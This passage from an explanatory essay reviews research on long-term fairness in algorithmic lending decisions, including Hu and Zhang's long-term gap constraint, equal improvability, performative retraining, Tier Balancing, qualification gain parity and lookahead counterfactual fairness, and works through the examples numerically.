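The long-term gap for T = 2 is 17.5 points. It comes entirely from the difference in starting finances, which the first round of lending reduced but did not remove.

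Hu and Zhang also measure a short-term gap in every round. This is the effect of group on that round's decision, either directly or through features the bank is not allowed to use because they stand in for group, as a postcode might. In the example, this gap is zero. Hu and Zhang look for the model that makes the fewest errors over all the rounds while keeping both the short-term and long-term gaps below chosen limits. Without the short-term limit, the model could make biased decisions along the way. The long-term limit is still needed because the short-term one does nothing about past disadvantage.

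Such a model is hard to find directly because the features people will have in round T depend on the model the bank is still choosing. Hu and Zhang therefore turn the limits into penalties and train repeatedly. They fit a first model to historical records, simulate how people would change under it, and fit a second model using the simulated people to calculate the gaps. They then simulate the effects of the second model and continue until the parameters stop changing. The final model is the best one for the population it produces. A different model might do better still on the population it produces, but Kehrenberg and colleagues note that such a model is usually much harder to find.

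Hu and Zhang prove that the process settles if people's features respond weakly enough to the model. They bound the strength of this response by 2mc(T − 1), where m is the largest distance between two possible sets of features and c reflects how strongly one round's features react to a change in the model. The bound grows with T, so the further ahead a bank looks, the weaker the feedback has to be. Their theorem requires the bound to be below β/γ, where β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. This fraction appears to be upside down, since the result they rely on, by Perdomo and colleagues, uses the stricter γ/β. Hu and Zhang concede that even their looser condition may be hard to meet in practice, although in their experiments training settled when loans had a moderate effect on people's finances.

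The first test of the method used 5,000 simulated applicants over five rounds. Repaying a loan improved an applicant's finances and defaulting worsened them. The comparison models treated all the records as a single fixed dataset.

| Model | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 5 | Long-term gap, round 1 | Long-term gap, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 91.2% | 91.7% | 5.8 points | 34.0 points |
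| Demographic parity | 73.5% | 72.5% | 18.0 points | 48.1 points |
| Equal opportunity | 82.9% | 81.4% | 8.0 points | 35.2 points |
| Hu and Zhang | 80.1% | 69.2% | 4.0 points | 0.2 points |

Hu and Zhang's model almost eliminated the long-term gap and kept the short-term gap at or below 1.2 points in every round. The model with demographic parity had short-term gaps of 21 to 23 points, larger than those of the unconstrained model. This is probably because it had to use group membership directly to equalise approvals between groups with different finances, and Hu and Zhang count any direct use as unfair.

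The second test started from the records of 3,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan and simulated the later rounds. By the fourth round, the long-term gap was 43.3 points for the unconstrained model and 0.3 for Hu and Zhang's. Their model was again less accurate, at 68.7% compared with 81.6% for the unconstrained model.

These losses of accuracy are large enough that at a real bank they would mean many more defaults or many more refusals of good borrowers. Hu and Zhang also gave their method the exact rule by which loans changed people's finances, while a bank would have to estimate this rule and would make mistakes. The experiments therefore show that a lender can keep decisions equal over several rounds if it knows the rule, but not how well the method would work with an estimated one.

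### A fair chance after rejection

A bank could also give rejected applicants in both groups the same chance of acceptance later. *Equal Improvability* (Guldogan et al., 2022) starts with a case in which the bank approves both groups at the same rate, but one group's rejected applicants are much further from the cut-off. Those applicants would need more effort to qualify and may give up.

Suppose the model gives each applicant a score and accepts anyone with at least 0.5. Equal improvability requires that

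P(best reachable score ≥ 0.5 | score < 0.5, A = 0) = P(best reachable score ≥ 0.5 | score < 0.5, A = 1).

The "best reachable score" is the highest score a person could get by improving her features with a fixed amount of effort. Only improvement (such as a higher salary or better grades) counts, not gaming. Guldogan and colleagues can also make some improvements require more effort than others, since publishing another paper is harder than raising one's grades a little.

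For example, a bank might reject 20 of 100 applicants in Group 0 and 60 of 100 in Group 1. If 10 of the 20 could qualify with the permitted effort, equal improvability requires that 30 of the 60 could too. Bounded effort, an older criterion, compares these numbers with the whole group, so the rates would be 10% and 30% and the same model would count as unfair. Another criterion, equal recourse, compares the average effort that rejected people would need to qualify. Gohar and colleagues point out that a few extreme cases can distort this average, whereas under equal improvability a person too far from the cut-off to qualify counts as only one person, no matter how far away they are.

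Equal improvability does not address the gap in current acceptance rates, which in the example are 80% for Group 0 and only 40% for Group 1. It also assumes that everyone can spend the same effort. Someone who works two jobs may find an evening course far harder to fit in than someone who works one, even if the course would raise both their scores equally.

Guldogan and colleagues train a model by calculating the best improvement each rejected person could make and adding a penalty when the groups' prospects differ. They tried three versions of the penalty. The following results are for the version that compares how far each group's rejected members remain from acceptance after that improvement. Disparity here is the largest difference between one group's chance of qualifying and the chance for all rejected people.

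| Data | Error without penalty | Error with penalty | Disparity without penalty | Disparity with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 22.1% | 24.6% | 11.7 points | 0.2 points |
| German credit | 22.0% | 23.7% | 4.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Californian incomes | 18.4% | 19.3% | 3.1 points | 0.6 points |

The loss of accuracy is much smaller than in Hu and Zhang's experiments, though the two methods have different aims and were tested on different data. The disparities in the real datasets were also small to begin with. The German result is the least certain, because that dataset has only 1,000 people and the disparity varied by almost a percentage point between training runs.

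These figures describe only what rejected people could do, so Guldogan and colleagues simulated several rounds in which people improved and the bank updated its cut-offs. The groups' features became similar faster under equal improvability than under demographic parity, bounded effort or equal recourse. A person counted as truly qualified here if her feature was in the top fifth of the population, so more similar features also meant more similar status. Fair chances of a favourable decision later can therefore help to equalise status, at least when effort works as it does in the simulation.

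That assumption gives very large gains to people who narrowly miss the cut-off. A rejected person at a distance d below it improves by 1/(d + 0.25)², so someone 0.1 below gains about 8.2 and someone 2 below gains about 0.2. The groups' initial standard deviations were between 0.5 and 2, so someone who narrowly missed could move past almost everyone the bank had accepted. However, Guldogan and colleagues report that equal improvability also helped under a different model of effort, in which most of the other criteria made the groups less alike.

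### Retraining without driving a group away

Hu and Zhang's method needs a causal model of how people change. A lender without one could retrain on whoever applies next, but this can make predictions steadily worse for a minority. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a service must use a single estimate for everybody. The true value is 1 for people in Group 0, who make up 70% of users, and 0 for people in Group 1.

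The estimate with the lowest average squared error is 0.70, which gives an error of 0.09 for Group 0 and 0.49 for Group 1. Because people leave a service that works badly for them, Group 1 shrinks from 30% of users to 26%. The retrained estimate is 0.74, which is even less accurate for Group 1, and its share falls to about 21%. Eventually only Group 0 remains, and the service's average error is zero because everyone in Group 1 has left.

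Common fairness remedies can stop retraining from settling. One remedy gives extra weight to the people for whom the model currently works worst. In another of Jin and colleagues' examples, this makes the estimate alternate between 0.2 and −0.2 forever, because each correction leaves the other group with the larger error. Another remedy, penalising differences between the groups' errors, can make the loss non-convex. Retraining is then no longer guaranteed to settle, though it still may.

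Jin and colleagues instead penalise the square of each group's error. Their new loss is

L + ρ Σ p_s L_s²,

where L is the average error, p_s is group s's share of the population, L_s is its error and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring makes large errors count disproportionately. In the example, an error of 0.49 becomes 0.24 while an error of 0.09 becomes 0.008, so the model has more reason to serve Group 1. A second version squares each person's error and therefore works for a lender that does not record group membership. A third increases a group's weight according to its error in the previous round.

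They prove that retraining with these losses settles if the population does not react too strongly to the model. A stronger penalty makes this condition harder to meet. If the largest possible error is 1 and the loss is equally curved everywhere, setting ρ to 1 halves the strongest reaction that the guarantee allows. They also prove that, in the special case where two groups change only in size and larger gaps in error drive more of the minority away, a larger ρ never widens the final gap.

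The penalty cannot always keep a group from leaving. In the example with 70% and 30%, setting ρ to 1 lowers the first estimate from 0.70 to about 0.63, and Group 1 shrinks to 27.5% of users instead of 26%. But as long as Group 0 is in the majority, the estimate stays closer to Group 0's value, so Group 1 still disappears, though more slowly. The guarantee does not cover this case, because each round's losses carry over in full to the next.

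The experiments all simulated how people would react. Each group's share partly recovered each round and could not fall below a fixed minimum. Stronger penalties gave smaller gaps in error and more balanced participation, both on simulated data and on credit records in which people also adjusted their features to the model. The penalties also helped in tests on images of handwritten digits, but some runs were unstable, and the proofs do not apply to the neural network used in those tests.

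Jin and colleagues aim for a model that predicts about equally well for each group and keeps both groups in the population. Unlike Hu and Zhang, they do not need to know how a loan changes someone's finances. A lender could meet both aims and still find that one group is much less able to repay.

### Equal decisions with unequal status

The same is true of equal decisions, the objection Zuo and colleagues raised against Hu and Zhang. In the earlier example with two rounds of lending, the bank might instead approve 60% of all applicants by lottery, regardless of their finances.

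| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, round 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| Approved, round 2 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| Strong finances, round 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 40.0 points |
| Strong finances, round 2 | 82.4% | 59.2% | 23.2 points |

The bank satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity in both rounds, and its long-term gap in decisions is zero, but Group 1 is still 23 points behind. That 23-point gap is down from 40 only because we assumed that loans often help people with weak finances. If loans changed nobody's finances, the gap would have stayed at 40 points and the bank would still have passed the same tests.

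The gap in status can grow while decisions become equal. In Hu and Zhang's simulation, one group's financial status rises by 1.0 in every round and the other's by 0.2, whatever the bank does. If the group with the larger increase also started ahead, as the growing gaps under the ordinary models suggest, these increases alone would add 3.2 to the gap by the fifth round. Loans would be unlikely to offset this, since the better-off group would repay more often and so gain more from them. Hu and Zhang's tables include accuracy and gaps in decisions, but not each group's resulting financial status.

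Defenders of fair decisions can reply that access to credit is itself what a bank owes people. Congress took this position in 1974, when it stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's purpose was to make credit "equally available to all creditworthy customers" regardless of sex or marital status. A loan gives someone a chance to start a business or move to a better job, which she can use well or badly. If she uses it well and an employer then underpays her because of her group, her complaint is against the employer. A bank that tried to equalise its customers' results would have to take an interest in how they lived.

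This reply works best for goods that rarely hurt the people who receive them, such as a job interview or a place on a free course. It works less well for loans. Liu and colleagues found that a borrower who is likely to default can expect to end up worse off, so equal access to such loans is not much of a benefit. The Act avoids this problem by promising equal access only to creditworthy customers, but that makes access depend on status. A person's low status may itself result from discrimination by employers, as in Kusner and colleagues' example.

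## The case for equalising future status between groups

If discrimination has made a group less creditworthy, lending equally to the creditworthy members of every group does little to help it. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, argue that non-discrimination is rarely a goal in itself, and that people support it because they expect it to benefit society. They call a policy equalising if the proportions of qualified people in each group converge to the same value over time, whatever they were at the start.

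Once groups have equal status, much of the conflict between criteria for fair decisions disappears. In the first lending example, demographic parity conflicted with equal opportunity because 80 people in one group and 40 in the other could repay. If 60 in each could repay, and their credit records reflected this equally well, a bank with a single cut-off would satisfy both criteria. The benefit would extend to other lenders' decisions, since people who can repay one lender can usually repay another.

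Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019), in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*, ask whether a fair model should guarantee equal allocation today or similar qualifications in the long run. They leave the ethical choice open but show why the two goals can differ. A wrongly rejected person in a well-off group may easily fix whatever counted against her, while someone in a poorer group may need years to do so.

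### Effort and role models

Heidari and colleagues measure effort by rank within a person's own group. Suppose two students each study for 5 hours a week, which puts each above 40% of her own group. Studying 10 hours would put the first student above 60% of her group, an effort of 0.2. Fewer people in the second student's group have free evenings, so 10 hours would put her above 90%, an effort of 0.5. If a better predicted grade is worth 0.3 to each of them, the first will study more and the second won't, so the gap between them grows even though the model's rule is the same for both.

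In the simulation, people learn what to change by imitation. Each person looks for the individual in the data whose features would bring her the largest reward after subtracting the effort of changing, and copies those features if the reward exceeds the effort. People mostly copy members of their own group, because a feature level that is common in another group may be rare in theirs and so take more effort to reach.

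Heidari and colleagues tried this on a dataset of students' grades, using measures from research on segregated cities to see how far men's and women's qualifications separated. A mild fairness constraint on the grade predictions reduced clustering, the tendency of similar students to be of the same sex. A strong constraint left the students more clustered than at the start. Heidari and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. A woman who gets a better prediction without changing anything has less reason to study, but she also becomes a role model for other women. Economists have long disagreed about affirmative action for the same reason.

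The students' responses were simulated, so we can't infer from the experiment which effect is stronger in a real school. Heidari and colleagues also warn that separation isn't always unfair, since groups may willingly specialise in different things.

### Where repeated decisions lead

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, replace imitation with a simpler rule and follow it over many rounds. They track each group's qualification rate, α, which in lending is the share of the group able to repay. The bank can't observe who is able to repay, but it sees a score that tends to be higher for those who are. Its most profitable policy is then to approve everyone who scores above a cut-off. Even without a fairness rule, the cut-offs usually differ between groups, because the same score means a lower chance of repayment in a group where a smaller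 share can repay.

After each decision, a person has some chance of being able to repay in the next round. The chance depends on her present status, the decision and her group. The new rate is

α′ = α g₁ + (1 − α) g₀,

where g₁ is the average chance that someone able to repay stays able, and g₀ is the average chance that someone unable to repay becomes able. Both averages depend on how many people of each kind get a loan.

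Zhang and colleagues use the following chances in one of their illustrations.

| Present status and decision | Chance of being able to repay next round, Group 0 | Same, Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Able, gets a loan | 90% | 70% |
| Able, refused | 50% | 50% |
| Unable, gets a loan | 50% | 50% |
| Unable, refused | 40% | 10% |

The two groups are the same size, and the bank gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses from a default. In both groups, scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 for people who can repay and −5 for people who can't, and a standard deviation of 5 in each case.

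Suppose that 600 of 1,000 people in Group 0 and 300 of 1,000 in Group 1 can repay at first. Under demographic parity, the bank earns most by lending to about 44% of each group. In Group 1 this means about 270 people who can repay and 168 who can't. The number able to repay in the next round is

270 × 0.7 + 30 × 0.5 + 168 × 0.5 + 532 × 0.1 ≈ 341.

In Group 0 the bank lends to about 412 people who can repay and 26 who can't, which gives

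412 × 0.9 + 188 × 0.5 + 26 × 0.5 + 374 × 0.4 ≈ 627.

The gap has fallen from 30 to 28.6 percentage points. The next table repeats the calculation for the other rules and adds the gap each rule leads to if the bank keeps applying it.

| Rule | Able to repay next round, Group 0 | Able to repay next round, Group 1 | Gap next round | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 68.1% | 28.5% | 39.6 points | 53 points |
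| Equal opportunity | 66.1% | 30.7% | 35.4 points | 39 points |
| Demographic parity | 62.7% | 34.1% | 28.6 points | 27 points |

The last column gives the gap at equilibrium, where the qualification rates no longer change between rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists whenever the cut-offs change smoothly with the qualification rates. There may be several equilibria, and the rates may swing back and forth without settling, so the comparisons below apply only where there is exactly one equilibrium.

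Both fairness rules narrow the gap here because they move loans towards Group 1, and a loan improves everyone's chances. Zhang and colleagues call this improvement the leg-up effect. Being accepted can instead lower people's chances if they feel less need to keep up their qualifications. When the groups' scores are equally informative but their chances differ, both rules narrow the long-run gap if the leg-up effect is stronger and widen it if the loss of motivation is stronger, though in borderline cases the gap stays the same. In one of their simulated cases with a leg-up, the gap was 61.3 points under profit-seeking alone, 48.7 under equal opportunity and 36.1 under demographic parity. In one with lost motivation, the gaps were 18.5, 21.1 and 28.0 points, in the same order.

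Liu and colleagues' lending model fits neither description, because its loans help people who can repay and harm those who can't. Zhang and colleagues treat such mixed cases separately and report that slight changes in the chances can reverse the conclusion. Their main result therefore gives little reassurance about loans that do serious damage when they fail. It applies better to job training or college places, as long as even weak candidates gain something from being accepted.

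The groups may also respond identically to decisions but differ in how their scores relate to their ability to repay. Zhang and colleagues study a case in which people able to repay score alike in both groups, but those unable to repay score lower in Group 1. If receiving a loan improves people's later ability to repay, and repaid loans are profitable enough, equal opportunity always narrows the gap between the groups. Demographic parity either narrows the gap or reverses it. In five of nine simulated cases it put the other group ahead, though never by more than 0.06 percentage points.

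A fairness rule can prevent equality that would have come about without it. Zhang and colleagues prove that if two groups would reach the same rate under plain profit-seeking, but their scores have different distributions, either rule will make their rates differ. Montaseri and Gohari (2024), in *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications*, find the same danger when a regulator fines institutions for unequal approval rates instead of forbidding them, and give conditions that avoid it. So anyone who wants equal status can't rely on equal decisions alone, and also needs to know how people respond to them. Zhang and colleagues concede that the probabilities their model uses to describe those responses can be extremely hard to measure.

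### The cause behind status

Ability to repay also has causes, and a group could show the same repayment rate as another for a while without being in an equally secure position. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tier Balancing*, therefore place the requirement on the hidden cause. In lending this is a person's socio-economic position, which they call her tier, H. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals the probability that she would repay. A series of K decisions starting in round T satisfies Tier Balancing if, afterwards, tier is statistically independent of group:

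H(T+K) ⊥ A(T+K).

Each tier must then make up the same share of every group. An applicant who inflates her recorded income doesn't help meet this requirement, because the false figure doesn't change her tier.

Tang and colleagues assume that a person's tier changes after each round according to

H′ = min{1, H × [1 + a(2D − 1) + b(2Y − 1)]}.

D is 1 if she gets the loan and Y is 1 if she would repay it. Each is 0 otherwise. The number a sets how strongly the decision affects her position, and b sets how strongly her own status affects it. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the bracket can take only four values.

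| | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a loan | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Refused | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Someone whose tier is 0.6 in one group might have a tier of 0.4 in the other. One round can make the two equal only if one of the four values is exactly 1.5 times another, and none is. Tang and colleagues prove more generally that a single round can't achieve Tier Balancing except in special circumstances. One exception is when everyone's two tiers happen to be in exactly the right ratio. Another is when the bank approves everybody and all the people who would repay belong to one group. The result depends partly on how few changes are possible, though. A bank that could also vary the size and terms of its loans would have more ways to make two people's tiers equal.

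Even perfect predictions can widen the gap in tiers in this model. A bank that lends to exactly the people who would repay satisfies equal opportunity, but its decisions multiply those people's tiers by 1.3 and everyone else's by 0.7. If the two versions of the person repay or default independently, the expected gap between their tiers grows from 0.2 to 0.292 in one round. Tang and colleagues prove that the average gap grows under a perfect predictor, given some assumptions about how tiers and outcomes are related, and it also grows in their simulations over 20 rounds.

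A series of decisions may equalise future status between groups even when no single decision can. Tang and colleagues simulated 20 rounds of lending by a counterfactually fair lender, using the same American credit scores as Liu and colleagues. The gap between groups narrowed for about 12 rounds and then widened. A lender would therefore have to keep checking the gap and changing its policy. Gohar and colleagues point out that Tier Balancing still needs an efficient algorithm to find such policies.

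### The lender's share of the gap

Defenders of fair decisions object that banks don't control wages or illness. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, offer a way to separate the lender's influence from the rest. They add up each person's gains and losses in qualification over all the rounds, and require the expected total to be the same for both groups:

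E[V(A = 0)] − E[V(A = 1)] = 0.

V is a person's expected total gain under the lender's policy, with her group set by intervention. Lear and Zhang call equality of V between groups qualification gain parity. They split any difference into three parts by comparing the real policy with two hypothetical ones. Under the first, the lender refuses everyone. Under the second, people's circumstances change as if they had received the real lender's loans, but each round's gain is calculated as if the lender had refused them in that round. The figures below are invented.

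| Source of gain, in points | Group 0 | Group 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that would happen with no loans | +3 | −1 | 4 |
| Later effects of earlier loans | +2 | +1 | 1 |
| Immediate effects of loans | +5 | +4 | 1 |
| Total | +10 | +4 | 6 |

Lear and Zhang call these the spurious, indirect and direct policy effects. Four of the six points would exist even if the bank closed, so the bank is responsible for only two. Whether it should also make up for the other four is a moral question, but the parties can at least argue about it with separate figures. These figures depend on a causal model, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the borrowers if the bank had never lent to them.

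The direct effect is related to benefit fairness, a rule for present decisions under which people who would gain equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one. If expected benefit is distributed the same way in both groups, this rule removes the direct effect. If the distributions differ, as they probably do where one group is poorer, a lender may have to choose between following the rule and equalising the groups' gains. In reinforcement-learning simulations of lending, the direct effect varied more during training than the indirect effect, which suggests that a lender can change the immediate effect of its loans more easily than the indirect one.

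Equal gains don't close an existing gap. If Group 0 starts at 80 and Group 1 at 40, and both gain 10, they remain 40 apart. Lear and Zhang therefore give a second version that adds the starting difference to the total, so that Group 1 has to gain more. Both versions also depend on how gains are measured. In their experiments, a gain is proportional to the change in the cube of a person's credit level, because they consider progress harder near the top. Rising from level 7 to 8 then counts almost nine times as much as rising from 2 to 3. A poorer group would need far more steps up to match a richer one, so "parity" on this measure doesn't necessarily mean equal progress.

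### Equal groups, unequal people

All of these measures compare groups, and a person can fare badly in a group that does well. A policy that ruined half of Group 1 and enriched the other half could leave the group's average status equal to Group 0's. Zhang and Liu's (2020) survey, *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms*, distinguishes group fairness, which equalises a statistic across groups, from individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar treatment.

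Tier Balancing compares whole distributions, which rules out that case but not every case like it. Suppose each group contains two equally common types of people. In Group 0 the first type has a tier of 0.6 and the second 0.4, and in Group 1 these are reversed. Both groups have the same distribution of tiers, so Tier Balancing holds, yet belonging to Group 1 lowers the tier of everyone of the first type by 0.2. Tang and colleagues' own measure of progress would detect this because it compares each person's tier with the one she would have had in the other group, which makes it stricter than their definition. The conditions in their one-step theorem also compare the same individual across groups, so the theorem may not rule out equalising only the distributions in a single round.

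A group's rate can also stay steady while many of its members change status. In the worked example, if the bank seeks only profit, the share of Group 1 able to repay settles at about 26%. In each round at this equilibrium, about 93 of every 1,000 members lose their ability to repay and about 93 others gain it.

This objection limits what equal group status can establish, but the aim still has some value. If employers underpay a whole group, it is reasonable to look for the harm, and for signs of recovery, in the group's repayment rate. Researchers can also estimate that rate from records, whereas no record shows how the same person's life would have gone in another group. Someone who cares about individuals as well as groups can add a requirement for individuals, and lookahead counterfactual fairness is one attempt to define it.

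### Equality through decline

A gap between groups also closes when the better-off group gets worse. Mouzannar and colleagues show that demographic parity can have this effect. Suppose 80% of the better-off group and 40% of the other are qualified, and the institution can tell who they are. It can equalise approval rates at 40% by rejecting half the qualified people in the better-off group, or at 80% by accepting unqualified people from the worse-off group. The first option is more profitable if the groups are equally large and accepting an unqualified person loses four times what accepting a qualified one earns. With the same payoffs, the second option is more profitable if the worse-off group is only a tenth of the population.

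The first option turns away 40 qualified people, and if acceptance helps people stay qualified, some of them will become unqualified. Mouzannar and colleagues find that demographic parity can make the groups equal at a lower level of qualification. They also identify conditions under which it makes the groups equal and raises qualification in both.

Tang and colleagues' model has a similar problem. Suppose only the decision affects people's tiers, with a = 0.2 and b = 0, and the lender treats both versions of a person alike. Approving them moves tiers of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.72 and 0.48, which widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.24. Refusing them moves the tiers to 0.48 and 0.32, which narrows the gap to 0.16. Unless approval takes the better-off version to the maximum tier of 1, the lender does better on this measure by refusing them.

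Whether a group has declined depends on what it is compared with. In the worked example, demographic parity leads to long-run rates of about 68% in Group 0 and 41% in Group 1, compared with 78% and 26% under plain profit-seeking. Group 0 ends 10 points lower than it would under profit-seeking, but still above its initial 60%. The average across both groups is also higher, at about 54.5% instead of 52%. Calling this levelling down would be misleading, though a member of Group 0 who missed out on a loan might still complain. Researchers have to report each group's rate alongside the gap to distinguish such a case from a real decline.

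In that example, lending policy can't lift Group 1 to Group 0's level. Even if the bank lent to everyone in Group 1, only 62.5% of the group would be able to repay in the long run, so complete equality would require Group 0 to fall from 78% to 62.5% or lower. The other option is to change people's chances directly. Zhang and colleagues prove that raising any of the chances in their model raises the group's long-run rate. Training for borrowers might do this, as might help for people whose applications fail. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) considers changing the financial penalties for late payment instead of the rule for choosing borrowers. If such measures gave Group 1 the same chances as Group 0, both groups would settle at 78% if the bank simply maximised profit.

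## Making each individual's future status fair: lookahead counterfactual fairness

Two groups can have the same repayment rate while some of their members are worse off than they would have been in the other group. Lookahead counterfactual fairness (LCF) rules this out by comparing each person's future status with the one she would have had in another group. Zuo and colleagues proposed the definition and worked out how to build a predictor that satisfies it.

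A model satisfies LCF if, for a person with features x in group a and for any other group b,

P(Y′(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Y′(A←b) = y | X = x, A = a), for every value y.

LCF applies Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness to future status, Y′, instead of the prediction. The comparison takes more steps than before because the other version of the person also receives a prediction and reacts to it. For Dana, a researcher would infer her unobserved traits from her file and imagine someone with those traits in the other group. She would then calculate what the model would predict for that version of Dana, how that version would respond, and how able she would then be to repay. LCF holds if Dana ends up equally able to repay in either group. If her file leaves her traits uncertain, she must have the same probability of reaching each level of ability in either group.

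A model can therefore satisfy LCF for people who respond in one way and violate it for people who respond in another.

### How people respond to the prediction

The definition allows any rule for how people respond, but Zuo and colleagues prove most of their results for one rule. Each unobserved trait changes from U to

U′ = U + η × (the slope of the prediction in U).

The slope is the gradient from the earlier two-trait example, where people moved by that amount. Here the slope is multiplied by a step size, η, which Zuo and colleagues interpret as how much effort people can make. If an extra unit of diligence raises the prediction by 0.3 and η is 2, a person's diligence rises by 0.6.

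People in this model respond by changing their traits, and their features and status then follow from the new traits. Every response is therefore improvement. The model doesn't cover people who change a feature without changing the underlying trait, such as someone who moves a debt into her brother's name.

Only the predictor's slope affects what people do. If a bank added 10 to everyone's prediction, nobody would behave differently. A linear predictor has the same slope for everyone, so both versions of a person improve by the same amount and the gap between them stays the same. This is why the counterfactually fair predictor in the earlier two-trait example left the gap at 2, and a linear predictor that used group membership directly would have done the same. To close the gap, the predictor needs a steeper slope for the worse-off version of the person.

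### A predictor that closes the gap

Zuo and colleagues start from a linear causal model. Each feature depends on one trait and on group, and status depends on the features and one further trait:

Xᵢ = αᵢUᵢ + βᵢA

Y = w₁X₁ + … + w_dX_d + γU_Y

Let Y̌ be the status the same person would have now if she belonged to the other group. Their Theorem 5.1 states that the following predictor satisfies LCF:

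Ŷ = p₁Y̌² + p₂Y̌ + p₃ + h(U), with p₁ = T/2 and T = 1/[η(Σ(wᵢαᵢ)² + γ²)].

The numbers p₂ and p₃ and the function h can be anything, so the lender can choose them to make the predictions accurate. (The proof in the appendix defines T the other way up, apparently by mistake, since the result needs the version above.)

The derivation has four steps.

1. One more unit of trait Uᵢ raises Y̌ by wᵢαᵢ, and it raises the person's actual status Y by the same amount. Group only adds a constant, so it doesn't affect either figure.
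2. A quadratic gets steeper as it rises. The slope of the prediction in Uᵢ is (2p₁Y̌ + p₂)wᵢαᵢ, plus the slope of h.
3. Each trait moves by η times its slope, and each unit of movement adds wᵢαᵢ (or γ) to status. Adding up the effects of all the traits gives Y′ = Y + (2p₁Y̌ + p₂)/T + H, where H collects the effects of h.
4. With p₁ = T/2, this becomes Y′ = Y + Y̌ + p₂/T + H.

For the other version of the person, Y and Y̌ swap places, so their sum stays the same. The remaining terms also stay the same because both versions start with the same traits. Both therefore reach the same future status. This holds for any trait values, so it also holds when the lender can only estimate them.

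In a small example, there is one feature, X = U_X + A, status is Y = X + U_Y, and η = 1. T is then 1/2 and p₁ is 1/4. The person in this example has U_X = 0.5 and U_Y = 0.2, and p₂, p₃ and h are zero.

| | In Group 0 | In Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Status now | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Status she would have in the other group | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Prediction, ¼Y̌² | 0.7225 | 0.1225 |
| Rise in each trait | 0.85 | 0.35 |
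| Future status | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Future status if the prediction were U_X + U_Y | 2.7 | 3.7 |

In Group 0 she is worse off, so the status she would have in the other group is higher and her prediction is steeper. She improves each trait by 0.85, just enough to catch up, compared with 0.35 in Group 1. Under a counterfactually fair predictor (last row), each trait rises by 1 in either group, and the difference of 1 in her status remains.

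### Unequal predictions, and no fixed level

The two versions of this person receive different predictions, 0.7225 and 0.1225. In a linear model, LCF requires such differences, because a counterfactually fair predictor leaves the gap in future status unchanged. The two versions of a particular person may happen to receive equal predictions, but this can't be true of everybody. Whether it is acceptable to treat people unequally for this purpose is a separate moral question.

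The version in Group 0 also has to put in more effort. She ends with traits of 1.35 and 1.05, while the version in Group 1 ends with 0.85 and 0.55 and gets the rest of her status from her group. Group still affects status in the same way. The gap in status between someone in Group 0 with the new traits and someone in Group 1 with the same traits would again be 1. The definition covers one round of responses, so the lender would have to start again in the next.

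LCF also doesn't determine how high the shared future status will be. In the example, both versions end at 2.4, and both would have done better under the counterfactually fair predictor. If h instead fell by 1 for each extra unit of either trait, people could raise their predictions by lowering their traits. Both versions would then end at 0.4, lower than even the worse-off version started, and the model would still satisfy LCF perfectly.

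In practice, the level depends on terms that the lender chooses for accuracy. Suppose both traits in the example are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the groups are equally common and h is linear. Squared error is then lowest when p₂ = −1.75, p₃ = 1.46 and h = 2(U_X + U_Y). The last row below uses these values for the same person.

| Predictor | Prediction, Group 0 | Prediction, Group 1 | Future status, Group 0 | Future status, Group 1 |
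|---|---|---|---|---|
| U_X + U_Y | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| ¼Y̌² | 0.72 | 0.12 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| ¼Y̌² with the terms chosen for accuracy | 0.61 | 1.76 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The predictions in the last row are close to the person's actual statuses of 0.7 and 1.7. Someone's group can be inferred from her traits and the status she would have in the other group, so a model given both can be accurate in a way that a counterfactually fair model can't. Compared with the first row, the version in Group 0 gains 0.2 in future status and the version in Group 1 loses 0.8. These changes result from fitting the predictor to present status and weren't chosen for their effect on either version. With other data, the shared level could have been higher or lower.

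With the extra terms at zero, the worse-off version got the higher prediction, but now her prediction is much lower than the better-off version's. If the bank lends only to people with high predictions, it may refuse her a loan, even though its model satisfies LCF.

### Narrowing the gap instead of closing it

Requiring equal future status can make predictions much less accurate, so Zuo and colleagues define a weaker requirement, relaxed LCF. It requires only that the gap between the two versions of each person be smaller after they respond than before.

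The size of the new gap follows from step 3 of the derivation. Subtracting one version's future status from the other's gives

new gap = |1 − 2p₁/T| × old gap.

The gap halves when p₁ = T/4 and disappears when p₁ = T/2. Between T/2 and T, the version who was behind overtakes the other, but by less than the original gap. Any p₁ between 0 and T satisfies the relaxed definition, so a lender can choose a value below T/2 and accept some inequality to get better predictions.

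The predictor doesn't have to be quadratic either. Theorem 5.2 allows any function of Y̌ plus any function of the traits, as long as the function of Y̌ gets steadily steeper and its slope rises by less than 2T for each unit of Y̌. If the slope rose faster, the worse-off version could overshoot by more than the original gap. Zuo and colleagues tried Y̌ to the power of 1.5 instead of Y̌² on simulated data, and the average gap fell by 28.2%, from 1.296 to 0.930.

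For more than two groups, Y̌ becomes the average of the statuses the person would have in all the other groups. This changes the value of p₁ that closes the gap. With three groups, p₁ = T/2 only halves each gap, and the lender needs p₁ = T to close it.

### Non-linear models

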